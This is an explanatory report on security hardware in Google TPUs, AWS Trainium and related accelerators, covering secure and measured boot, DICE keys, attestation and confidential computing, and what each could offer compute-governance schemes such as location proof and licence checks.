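# Security hardware in Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and other non-Nvidia AI accelerators

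## What must a chip contain before it can prove anything about itself?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU; Amazon has Trainium, AMD sells the Instinct line, Huawei sells Ascend, and Cerebras and Groq are among the smaller makers. Each of these chips sits beside a host, the server whose ordinary processor (CPU) sends it work. The operator, which runs the data centre where the host stands, may be the chip's maker, as Google is with its TPUs, or a buyer.

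Makers add security hardware to these systems for commercial reasons. They want to block doctored firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) and let customers rent a machine without exposing their data to its owner. People who work on AI governance think such hardware could also serve a regulator, a licensor or a treaty partner. Three governance functions matter here: proving where the chip is, preventing it from running without a valid licence, and reporting what its owner uses it for. All three require a chip that can produce evidence about itself that a distant stranger has reason to believe. This takes a handful of parts, which the chip uses in a fixed order from power-on.

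### Boot code, fuses and signatures

When the chip powers on, a small processor inside it starts running boot code from read-only memory. The factory builds this code into the silicon, so intruders cannot alter it later and the maker cannot fix bugs in it. The chip also has fuses, bits of memory that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. They typically hold two keys. One is the maker's public key, or a hash of it, which the chip needs to check signatures. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a design guide for chip identity, notes that many chips keep it in this kind of one-time-programmable memory. The other key is a secret number unique to the chip. According to Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the factory sets those fuses to a random value during production, and the boot code reads it at each start.

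Boot code and fused keys make up the root of trust, the small piece of hardware from which every other check starts. Everyone takes its code and keys as correct because there is nothing underneath to check them against.

The root of trust's first job is secure boot. The boot code loads the first stage of firmware, checks the maker's signature on it against the fused public key, and runs the stage only if the signature is valid. That stage then checks the next one in the same way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the sequence on Nvidia's H100 GPU: a security processor boots first, verifies the signature on a small loader, and starts it; the loader then verifies the much larger firmware that manages the GPU.

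Secure boot alone does not stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware, because the old signature remains valid. If version 3 has a security hole and the maker ships version 4, an attacker can put version 3 back and exploit the hole. Anti-rollback prevents this. Each firmware image carries a version number, the chip stores the lowest acceptable number in fuses or a protected counter, and the boot code rejects anything lower. Anti-rollback also matters for governance. Without it, if a maker added a licence check through a firmware update, an owner could remove the check by reinstalling older signed firmware.

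### Measured boot, with three stages

Secure boot controls what runs, but it leaves an outsider none the wiser about which of the maker's many signed versions actually ran. Measured boot supplies the record. Before a stage runs, the code already running computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes, and stores it. A chip does not have to keep a growing list of these. It can fold each new hash into one register:

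new = H(old || H(stage))

Here H is the hash function and || means "joined end to end". The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many servers, works this way. Software can hash new values into its boot registers but cannot set them to a value it chooses, and only a reset returns them to their starting value.

An imaginary accelerator has three boot stages: a bootloader, a security firmware, and a runtime firmware that schedules the actual work. In this example, their hashes are small numbers: 41, 07 and 63. Instead of computing the outer H, we write the old value and the new hash side by side and keep the remainder after dividing by 97.

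| Stage | Old value | Hash of stage | Joined | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 00 | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Security firmware | 41 | 07 | 4107 | 33 |
| Runtime firmware | 33 | 63 | 3363 | 65 |

A clean start ends at 65. Now let someone slip in a doctored security firmware whose hash is 08. The middle value becomes 34 and the final one 68, even though the runtime firmware is untouched. Order matters as well: run the genuine runtime firmware before the genuine security firmware and the register ends at 80. The doctored stage cannot cover its tracks, because its hash went into the register before it got to run, and from then on it can only fold in more. (With remainders on 97, of course, a forger could find some extra value that brings the total back to 65 in a few seconds. A real hash such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a way to do it.)

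Folding the measurements into one value is compact, but a wrong value does not by itself show which stage was wrong. Gu and colleagues found that reports from Nvidia's H100 instead carry 64 separate measurement records, so a checker can see which one differs.

### A key that depends on the firmware

Anyone can claim that a chip's register holds the number 65, so the chip must sign the number with its device identity key, a secret key that no other chip holds. The key comes with a certificate in which the maker states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine part.

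A widely used scheme, DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), goes a step further and makes the key itself depend on the firmware. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard written for components that lack a Trusted Platform Module, has the chip do the following after a reset. It hashes the first stage of firmware. It combines that hash with the chip's fused secret through a one-way function, for example

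derived secret = H(device secret || H(first stage))

It then blocks all access to the device secret, erases traces of it from memory, and starts the first stage, passing it the derived secret. The derivation is the same fold as before, except that it starts with a secret instead of zero.

Doctored firmware gets a different derived secret, and therefore different keys, so it can't sign as the genuine version even if it identifies itself as that version. The standard also covers the debug port, an obvious route to the device secret. While debugging is on, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros.

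Google's profile repeats the step at every stage. Each stage uses its own secret in place of the device secret, mixes it with the next stage's hash, configuration and mode (normal, debug or recovery), and passes the result to that stage. It also signs a certificate for the next stage's public key. The earlier secrets must be inaccessible before the next stage starts. In the three-stage example, the device key certifies the bootloader's key, which certifies the security firmware's key, which certifies the runtime firmware's key. An outsider can therefore follow the certificates from the running software back to the maker. The H100 does something similar on a smaller scale, mixing a fused secret with firmware measurements to get an attestation key, which the fused identity key then certifies.

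DICE requires outsiders to trust two things they cannot check. The first is the engine that derives the key. It does not measure itself, and some makers can update it, so an outsider cannot tell from the resulting key that it has changed. The second is that nobody has kept a copy of the device secret, since anyone with a copy can impersonate the chip perfectly. The Trusted Computing Group allows for the manufacturer or the owner to know the secret, depending on how the factory installed it. Google's profile addresses this by requiring either that the factory destroy its copy or that the chip combine its own random number with one from outside. The maker's word may be enough for a cloud customer, but it may well not be for two rival states verifying a treaty.

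### Attestation and what the verifier compares

Attestation is a signed statement by a device of what it is and what software it runs. The party that checks the statement against the values it expects is the verifier. (The word has a looser life in policy writing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for technical assurances about, say, a model's fairness or performance, which is a different thing.)

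The verifier first sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and its measurements. Without the nonce, an operator could record an accurate report on Monday, load doctored firmware on Tuesday, and replay Monday's report with its signature still valid. If the verifier sent 5512 on Monday and 9083 on Tuesday, it would reject the replayed report because it contains the wrong number. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but not what the chip will be running an hour later or where it is.

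The verifier then checks the chip's report, and Nvidia's procedure is a fair model of how this works. The verifier first follows the chain of certificates, five of them on the H100, from the chip's attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. Gu and colleagues point out that it uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain, and verifies the signature on the report. Finally, it fetches a reference manifest, a signed list of the hashes that each firmware and driver version should produce, and compares each measurement with it. In the toy example, the manifest lists 65, so the verifier accepts 65 and rejects 68. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI workloads on protected CPUs and GPUs, relies on the same certificate, revocation and manifest checks.

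A match shows that the chip runs firmware the maker has published, but not what that firmware does. The maker also supplies the certificates, revocation answers and reference values. Open root-of-trust designs such as Caliptra and shared formats for evidence could reduce this dependence on the maker.

### Admitting an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine

Customers mostly encounter attestation as part of confidential computing, which runs work in a hardware-isolated area that the operator cannot read. Cloud operators use a program called a hypervisor to divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can ordinarily read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory under a key that the hypervisor never gets. The CPU also produces an attestation report so that the customer can check the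 set-up before sending any data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV, of which SEV-SNP is the stronger form.

This protection ends at the edge of the CPU. By default, the confidential machine treats every attached device as untrusted and exchanges data with it through a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the hypervisor can read. This is acceptable for a disk because the machine can encrypt the data first and the disk can store it without decrypting it. But an accelerator has to compute on unencrypted data. AMD (2023) explains in a white paper on trusted devices that the accelerator must therefore take part in the protection, using its own keys.

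Three standards let a host admit a device properly:

- SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) handles identity. The host requests the device's certificates and measurements, and the two sides agree on keys for a private channel.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the link. It encrypts and authenticates the traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between CPU and device, with keys that exist only at the two ends. A probe on the connector picks up ciphertext, and the receiving end detects any tampering.
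- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs the assignment of the device, or a slice of it, to one particular confidential machine.

TDISP has four states. In Unlocked, host software can configure the device freely, but the device cannot access the confidential machine's private memory. In Locked, the security settings are frozen while the confidential machine examines the device's certificates, its measurements, and an interface report on how its registers appear in memory. Without the freeze, the hypervisor could present a clean configuration and change it after the inspection. These checks reveal whether the hypervisor has mapped the registers wrongly or substituted another device. The device moves to Run only if the confidential machine accepts the results, and it can then read and write private memory directly. A forbidden change, such as moving the registers, sends the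 device to Error, and it must erase the customer's data before it returns to Unlocked.

AMD has designed the host's half of this, SEV-TIO, for its server CPUs, but the accelerator must provide its own half. IDE in particular needs encryption circuits at the accelerator's end of the link, which a firmware update cannot add.

### Nvidia as the yardstick

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have nearly all of the above. The latest generation, Rubin, is the third with confidential computing, after Hopper and Blackwell, according to NVIDIA, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that shipments have begun. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the GPU die, secure boot, attestation, and a confidential mode that needs an Intel or AMD CPU with matching features. Its threat model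 includes software rollback, but not denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks. Hopper leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted, Blackwell encrypts it for groups of up to eight, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack makes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs a single protected domain. Blackwell can use TDISP and IDE with a compatible CPU, and bounce buffers otherwise. A newer option lets an AI developer control a whole dedicated server while locking out the data centre's owner; Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) dates it to 21 October. Confidential computing slows the GPUs only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its table for one large model on Blackwell Ultra shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%.

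Nvidia sets the standard for features, but much less so for openness. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together the H100's design from patents, forum posts and intercepted driver traffic. When they scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, confidential mode blanked out 99.78% of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains them. Scale also makes attestation harder. A talk on Nvidia's attestation in the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists among the challenges attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

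### Inside the accelerator or around it

The H100 can have security hardware both around the accelerator and inside it. Some boards carry a separate Microchip controller that checks the GPU's early firmware, and boot code in the GPU's own silicon checks the same firmware. Other makers may have only one of these two kinds of security, and which one they have makes a large difference.

A well-protected host can attest its own firmware, operating system and drivers, and perhaps the firmware image it sent to the accelerator. But if the accelerator has no key of its own, the host cannot prove which accelerator is in the slot, or that the chip is still running the firmware it received. Any licence check in the host also stays behind if an operator moves the accelerator to another server, while keys and checks inside the accelerator move with it. However, a host or circuit board is far easier to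 change than silicon, so security outside the chip may be the only kind anyone can still add to accelerators already in use.

### Five readiness levels

The governance functions require different parts. Proof of location needs an identity key and fresh, quickly signed answers. A licence check needs secure boot, anti-rollback and a way to tell that a licence has expired. Usage reports need counters that the owner cannot falsify and a key to sign the totals. A chip can be close to ready for one function and far from ready for another, so each rating applies to one chip and one function.

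| Readiness level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| In service | The function works today on hardware that customers or the maker already use. |
| Needs firmware | The silicon has the necessary parts; the maker would have to write and sign new firmware, or change a configuration. |
| Needs a host or board change | The accelerator can stay as it is, but the server or circuit board around it needs a new part, such as a security controller or a different CPU. |
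| Needs new silicon | The accelerator lacks something that nothing outside it can replace, such as a fused secret. |
| Not documented | Public sources do not settle the matter. The feature may exist. |

The levels "in service", "needs firmware" and "needs a host or board change" all count as possible without redesign, meaning without changing the accelerator's silicon. They measure how much engineering is needed, not whether anyone is willing to do it. "Needs firmware" can be hard to meet in practice, because secure boot rejects any firmware the maker has not signed, including a regulator's.

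## What security hardware do Google's TPUs have?

For most of the TPU's history, Google has both made the chip and run the data centres that use it. Google therefore built the security hardware to check for itself that the machines in its fleet are genuine and run the software it put on them. It had little reason to let anyone else check. Much of this hardware is on the circuit board or in the host, and Google describes those parts in detail. It has published far less about the inside of the TPU.

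### Titan, a separate chip on the board

Titan is a small, low-power chip that Google first designed in 2014 and now puts on servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, it has its own processor, memory, encryption circuits and random number generator. Titan sits between another processor and the flash chip that holds that processor's boot firmware, so it can inspect the firmware before the processor runs any of it. The other processor may be the server's CPU, its remote-management controller or a machine-learning accelerator.

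When a server powers on, Titan holds the CPU in reset so that it can't execute anything. Titan runs its own boot code from read-only memory, tests its memory for tampering and checks the signature on its own firmware. It mixes that firmware's identity into its keys, much as DICE does. The firmware then checks the signature on the CPU's boot firmware, and Titan lets the CPU start only if the signature is valid. The CPU loads the later stages itself and can send their measurements to Titan. Google can therefore identify the boot firmware and operating system from the first instruction onwards.

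Titan checks signatures again whenever someone updates the CPU's firmware, so a forged image never reaches the flash chip. Titan's own firmware carries a security version number, which Google raises each time it fixes a vulnerability. Titan can prove this number to Google's network even if earlier versions of its firmware had vulnerabilities.

Each Titan gets its identity in the factory, from a secret burned into its fuses. The main weakness of any fused secret is that somebody may have kept a copy, and Google designed the process to guard against this. It takes place at the contractor that packages and tests the chips, in a room with four cameras and no people. A machine presses each new chip onto a bed of pins, where a second Titan, which Google calls the Scribe, powers it on and sends it provisioning firmware. The new chip checks the firmware's signature, generates the secret with its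 own random number generator, and burns it into its fuses. The chip derives all its later keys from this secret, which the Scribe never has access to.

The Scribe receives only a short record containing the chip's public key. The new chip authenticates the record with a key that Google built into the circuit design, and the Scribe adds its own signature and uploads the record to a Google database. Someone who stole the Scribe could not use it to create false identities, because it keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. It has to fetch an encrypted copy of the key from Google each time it starts.

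When a server joins Google's network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key in that database. This lookup serves the same purpose as an Nvidia GPU's certificate chain, but it takes place inside Google, whereas Nvidia's customers can check the chain themselves. A regulator who cannot consult the database has little reason to trust a Titan signature unless Google vouches for the key in some other way.

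### Titanium, and the move onto the chip

Titan's position on the board also makes it vulnerable. It is linked to the processor it protects by a fairly slow connection, and an attacker with access to the board can tamper with that connection to bypass Titan's checks. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, acknowledges this and gives it as a reason to put roots of trust inside larger chips.

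Titanium is Google's name for all the security hardware in its data centres. It includes Titan, motherboards without spare connectors or debug ports, separate processors that encrypt storage and network traffic, and confidential virtual machines. It also includes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that a chip designer builds into the silicon of a CPU or accelerator. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and debug settings, and signs the results with a key that never leaves the chip. By design, the security perimeter is the silicon package, the sealed unit that holds one or more pieces of silicon. Google says it distrusts everything outside the package, including circuit boards, connectors and cables.

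Part of Titanium's protection comes from Google's control plane, the software that manages its fleet. It compares each machine's attestation with what Google expects and assigns no work to machines that fail the check. Anti-rollback also depends partly on the control plane. Titan rejects firmware that Google has revoked, and the control plane withholds work from any machine still running a version with a known vulnerability. This works well in a fleet where every machine depends on Google's network for its jobs.

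It is hard to tell how much of Titanium Google's TPUs use. Google Cloud lists TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps to secure, but doesn't specify a generation. Its description of confidential computing mentions data on the CPU or GPU, but not the TPU. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. Google calls the result the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, but does not list what it added to the chip, the board or the host. An enclave is normally an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Google claims only that the TPU version's privacy and security are "comparable" to those of a typical enclave.

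### Ironwood's integrated root of trust

The seventh generation, Ironwood, is the first for which Google lists security features in the TPU chip itself. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, presented the chip at the Hot Chips conference and described confidential computing as a key requirement for both Google's own teams and its cloud customers. They listed three things:

- an integrated root of trust, which supports secure boot;
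- hardware support for secure test and debug;
- hardware support for two PCIe features, Data Object Exchange (DOE) and Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA).

DOE gives the host and the device a mailbox for exchanging messages. CMA lets them run SPDM, the identity protocol, typically through that mailbox. So Ironwood has hardware for reporting its identity and firmware to the host. This almost certainly requires a device identity key, though Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy do not mention one.

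Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy also do not mention IDE, the standard for encrypting the PCIe link, or TDISP, the standard for assigning a device to one confidential virtual machine. A host could perhaps identify an Ironwood chip reliably and still have to send it data over an unencrypted connection. The public description does not cover where the chip's key comes from, who signs its certificate, which firmware stages the chip measures, how it prevents rollback, or whether anyone outside Google can obtain the reference values. The root of trust could be Caliptra, given what Google wrote about TPUs a year earlier, but Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy call it only "iROT".

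These gaps matter for governance. An engineer who wanted Ironwood to sign reports of its own use could learn from public sources that the chip has a root of trust and a way to pass authenticated messages to the host, but would have to ask Google about almost everything else. Besides its fast link to the host, each Ironwood chip has a slower PCIe link to the board's management controller. This link could also be useful, because a message from the chip need not pass through the CPU that runs the customer's software.

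### One request to Private AI Compute

The most detailed public account of TPU security in use concerns Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs Gemini models for phone features too demanding for the phone itself. Google says nobody but the user can access the data, not even Google. Google asked the security firm NCC Group to examine the service, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. That report and Google's own account are detailed enough for a reader to follow a single request, such as one to summarize private messages.

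1. The phone obtains an anonymous token. It proves to a Google server that it is a genuine device, using a certificate from its manufacturer, and the server signs a token that it cannot read. The token later shows that the sender may use the service without revealing who the sender is.
2. The phone connects through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly runs. The relay knows the phone's network address but cannot read the request. Google processes the request but does not see the address.
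3. The phone opens an encrypted channel to a frontend server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU.
4. The frontend server passes the request over another encrypted channel to an orchestration server, which also runs in an AMD confidential virtual machine and picks a TPU machine for the job.
5. The TPU machine decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an answer.
6. Another group of servers, again in CPU enclaves, filters the answer for policy violations and copyrighted text. The answer then goes back to the phone, and Google discards the data when the session ends.

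Step 3 depends on a chain of trust that stays within Google. The phone's software contains a public key for the service. The private key stays in Keystore, a Google service that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. Keystore decrypts messages for a frontend server only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the program that schedules work across Google's network. Borg Prime, which Anderson and colleagues call "the central gatekeeper", issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The servers behind the frontend also use Borg Prime's tokens to identify themselves to one another.

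The phone trusts a key and relies on Google to ensure that only the right servers can use it. It does not check the server's hardware evidence against values of its own.

### Where the isolation comes from

In steps 3, 4 and 6, the CPU itself isolates the data, using AMD's SEV-SNP.

Google describes different protections for the TPU machine in step 5, which it calls a hardened TPU platform. Titan anchors an attestation that covers the machine from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system. The machine runs only approved software and has no shell access, so administrators cannot log in and type commands, even in an emergency. Physical security keeps attackers out of the building.

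Against a dishonest administrator without physical access to the machines, this may well be as good as an enclave. But a confidential virtual machine is meant to stay private even if an attacker takes over the host's operating system, whereas the TPU platform, as Google describes it, relies on that operating system for protection. If an attacker exploits a flaw in it after start-up, Titan's record still shows the approved version. Physical security depends on guards and locked doors, which attestation cannot verify.

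The attestation that Google describes ends at the operating system, and Google does not say whether it includes the TPU's firmware. Google also mentions memory encryption as a defence for Private AI Compute, but does not say whether it covers the TPU's memory or only the CPU's.

### NCC Group's review

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the work between spring and autumn 2025. They spent 21 of those days on the architecture, 20 on the cryptography of the encrypted channels, 44 on selected components such as the relay and the frontend server, and 15 on the public report.

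The consultants spent very little of that time on the isolating hardware. They assessed the design of the hardened TPU platform as part of the architecture review. AMD's confidential computing platform was out of scope, as were the phone apps and the code of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. The review is good evidence about how the service fits together and about the software the consultants read, but weak evidence about whether a TPU machine would resist an attack.

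Anderson and colleagues list eleven findings, none of which concerns the TPU hardware. They rate three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory by flooding it with messages. The third allows a timing attack on anonymity. If only one person asks for a token just before a request arrives, Google could work out who sent the request. The consultants thought this hard to exploit on a busy service, and Google said that the number of users adds enough noise to prevent it. One informational finding is that Google and a relay company could identify users if they worked together.

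The consultants also had to take a fair amount on trust. They lacked permission to look at the systems directly, so to check that a crashing server does not write private data to disk, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the programs. They also could not practically confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

They found strong protection against a malicious insider, since no single employee should be able to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. But their main conclusion was that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose data if it decided to. For instance, it could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a doctored frontend server that sends copies of users' data elsewhere. Only the relay would then still protect users, by hiding who had sent what.

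Anderson and colleagues think this power is unavoidable. A chip has to see the data it computes on, so whoever designs the chip can add a hidden way to leak that data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but AI models need millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks these methods can handle. The argument holds for any maker's accelerator, but it applies less well to Borg Prime. Google could let outsiders check which software its servers run and still design the chip itself, and that would make the false-token attack much harder to hide.

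As a first step, Google published a ledger with the hash of each program that Private AI Compute uses, and it adds the hash before the program handles any traffic. If Google later denied having used some version, the ledger could serve as evidence that it had. The ledger cannot show that a particular server is running a listed program at a particular moment. That requires checking an attestation, which Google does against reference values it keeps internally. In the autumn of 2025, only Google and auditors with internal access could verify whether someone had compromised the system. Google said then that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence from both the phone and the server, and confirm that it includes only programs that Google has endorsed and third parties can examine. Borg Prime would then no longer do all of the checking.

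### TPU 8tx: a new host for an existing chip

Private AI Compute is Google's own service, and cloud customers who rent TPUs for their own models have not had an equivalent. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that, according to Google's documentation, customers cannot currently attach TPUs to Google's confidential virtual machines.

TPU 8tx should change that. Google announced it on 9 November 2026 for regulated companies and governments that want to run models on sensitive data. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* describes its accelerator as the same silicon as TPU 8t, the training chip that Google introduced in April. For TPU 8tx, Google replaces its own Arm-based host CPU, Axion, with an AMD EPYC processor and connects the chips over Boardfly, a lower-latency network that it already uses for its inference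 chip, TPU 8i.

Google has given no ship date, and Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists all the eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". But AMD says its processors are "now powering" the hosts (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). Both statements may be true if Google is already running machines that customers cannot yet rent.

AMD and Google call TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. The hardened TPU platform has run since Trillium, so either Google does not count it as hardware-enforced, or the claim covers only TPUs that customers can rent.

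According to TechRadar's summary of AMD's explanation, the CPU's encryption feature, SEV, extends the protected area from the host to the accelerators. SEV checks a TPU's identity and security configuration before the TPU can read protected memory directly. This closely resembles the TDISP procedure, which AMD's server CPUs support through SEV-TIO. It is not public whether TPU 8tx follows TDISP or uses Google's own method.

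Google has not explained why it passed over Axion. TechRadar notes that every confidential virtual machine Google supports runs on AMD or Intel processors, and cites AMD's statement that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Google would have had to build and qualify a new protected environment before it could offer confidential virtual machines on Axion.

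TPU 8tx suggests that a maker can add confidential computing to an existing chip by changing the host, in this case about seven months after introducing the chip. But the host can only check a TPU's identity if the TPU can prove it, so the 8t silicon must already contain some device-side security. This is presumably a successor to Ironwood's root of trust, and the Axion systems leave it at least partly unused. A chip without such security hardware would gain much less from a new host. Whether Google could do the same with Ironwood depends on hardware that Google has not described, above all on whether the chip can encrypt its PCIe link.

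### What happens to the data inside a group of TPUs

A host can protect data in its own memory and, with the accelerator's help, on the way to the accelerator. The data is then held in the TPU's memory and, for any large model, also travels over the links between TPUs. Public descriptions of TPU 8tx are vague about protection in the TPU's memory and on these links.

| Where the data is | What is known for TPU 8tx |
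|---|---|
| Host memory | AMD's CPU encrypts it. |
| Between host and TPU | AMD says that data stays encrypted in transit, without naming a standard. |
| TPU memory | AMD describes hardware isolation while the TPU runs. Encryption is not documented. |
| Links between TPUs | Not documented, unless AMD's "in transit" includes them. |
| Between TPU and network card | TPU 8t has a direct path that bypasses the host. Its use and protection in 8tx are not documented. |

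Leaving TPU memory unencrypted may be a tolerable risk. The memory chips are stacked inside the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker cannot remove a module and read it elsewhere, as they might with a server's ordinary memory. They would have to open the package or probe inside it.

The links between chips are more exposed. In Ironwood, copper cables connect the TPUs within a rack and optical fibres connect the racks, in groups of up to 9,216 chips. When a model is too large for one chip, these cables carry its intermediate results, which an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct prompts or learn about the model. Google should distrust such cables under its own Titanium principle. Google Cloud says that some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms", which could refer to these links or to something else. Nvidia, by comparison, states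 which of its GPUs encrypt the traffic between them.

Google Cloud says TPU 8t can save time by moving data directly between its memory and the network card, bypassing the host's CPU and memory. Encryption in the host's memory doesn't protect data that takes this path. If TPU 8tx keeps the path, the TPU or the network card has to encrypt the data. If Google has switched it off, customers may lose some speed.

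### TPUs in customers' own data centres

These gaps matter more when TPUs run in buildings that Google does not guard, which is increasingly common. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres and has nearly 100 TPU customers. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do this with TPU 8tx, and that Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its own cloud. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, has argued that the new system lowers the risk of an operator reaching sensitive data, even in a third party's facility.

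The threat changes considerably when TPUs are on a customer's premises. Google designed Titanium with a "rogue insider" in mind, such as a repair technician who has a few minutes alone with a server and has to get past guards and metal detectors. A customer who owns the building has as much time as they like, can bring in any equipment, and doesn't have to hide it from anyone on site. Physical security is one of the hardened TPU platform's main defences, and here the customer provides it. AMD's memory encryption helps, but it doesn't fully protect against such an owner, because researchers have published attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines that start from physical access to the server's memory.

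Confidential computing in Google's data centre keeps the customer's data from Google, but in a bank's data centre it may have to keep a model's weights from the bank. The bank already controls its own data, so the secrets at risk are more likely to be the weights, which belong to Google or another developer. The owner of the weights then needs remote proof that the machine will not reveal them to people with physical access to it.

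When Google runs all the TPUs, it can tell from its own records where each one is and who rented it, and a regulator can demand those records without any special hardware. Once TPUs are in other companies' buildings, Google may know only where it delivered them. Evidence from the machine itself then becomes much more valuable to the regulator, and it matters more who can check that evidence.

Under Titanium's design, Google's control over a customer's TPUs depends on whether they must stay in contact with its control plane. If they must, Google can do what it does in its own fleet: look up each Titan in its database, refuse machines with revoked firmware, and notice when one stops responding. A rack that runs without any connection to Google, as a government might want for classified work, has only the checks inside the machine. Those can still stop forged firmware from starting, but a customer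 who wants to verify the rack would need Google's reference values and a way to confirm that each root of trust is genuine. Google has so far kept both largely within its own systems.

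## What protects Amazon's Trainium, and how much of it is in the chip?

Outsiders cannot check a TPU's evidence without Google's help, because Google keeps the reference values. Trainium customers can calculate the expected values themselves and check the signature against a certificate published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. But almost all the security hardware that AWS describes is in the server around Trainium, and the signed evidence covers the customer's software rather than the chip.

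Customers rent Trainium through EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which calls each rented machine an instance. Most instances are virtual machines. The Trn1, Trn2 and Trn3 instance types use the first, second and third generations of Trainium, and Trn2u is a variant of Trn2 for larger groups of chips. They all run on the Nitro System, a set of custom hardware and software. Its hardware comes from Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that also designs Trainium.

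### Nitro cards

In an older cloud server, the hypervisor runs on the same CPU as the customers' virtual machines and also handles networking, storage and administration. AWS moved those jobs onto cards that each have their own processor and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards connect to the main board over PCIe but are otherwise separate computers, and everything that enters or leaves the server passes through them. They encrypt stored data and network traffic. The encryption keys are readable only in the cards' memory, which neither the host CPU nor AWS staff can reach.

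The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. It keeps the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive. At power-on it starts from read-only code, then measures and verifies its early firmware. If the firmware is unchanged, keys protected by a Trusted Platform Module decrypt the data needed for the next stage. Otherwise the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. The Controller is also the only gateway between the server and AWS's management network, and it authenticates, authorizes and logs every command it receives.

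Trainium is on the other side of this divide, with the host CPU and the customer's software. The Nitro cards protect data on its way to and from the server, but not inside the accelerator. The Controller does manage the firmware of the server's other components, which may well include Trainium, but AWS names only the CPU and the remote-management controller and groups the rest as "all other system firmware".

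### The Nitro Security Chip

The Nitro Security Chip extends the Controller's control to the main board. While the server runs, it intercepts every attempt to write to the board's firmware storage and every operation on the slow management buses. It can also block the connection between the remote-management controller and the CPU. During start-up it holds the CPU in reset, as Google's Titan does, until the Controller has checked the firmware.

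The Security Chip matters most for "bare metal" instances, where a customer gets the entire server without the hypervisor that would ordinarily stop them from rewriting the firmware. The chip blocks those changes instead, so the next customer gets a server with unaltered firmware. It might protect Trainium in the same way, but that depends on where Trainium's firmware is stored and which bus leads to it, and AWS has not documented either.

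### The hypervisor and its verified core

Because the Nitro cards do so much of the work, the Nitro Hypervisor mainly allocates CPU, memory and devices. It assigns accelerators to virtual machines and helps the accelerators recover from hardware errors, which is the most direct connection AWS describes between Nitro and Trainium.

The hypervisor has no network software, no general file system and no way for anyone to log in. The Controller loads it from a read-only drive at start-up. If an intruder took over the hypervisor and tried to contact the Nitro cards, the cards would reject the attempt and raise an alarm. AWS can replace the hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, with almost no noticeable effect.

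The newest part is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component inside the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the only component that controls access to customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor must go through it to reach a virtual machine's memory, processor state or devices. AWS wrote the engine in Rust and proved mathematically that it follows its specification, never crashes, makes no memory errors, and keeps each virtual machine's data from being read or altered without authorization.

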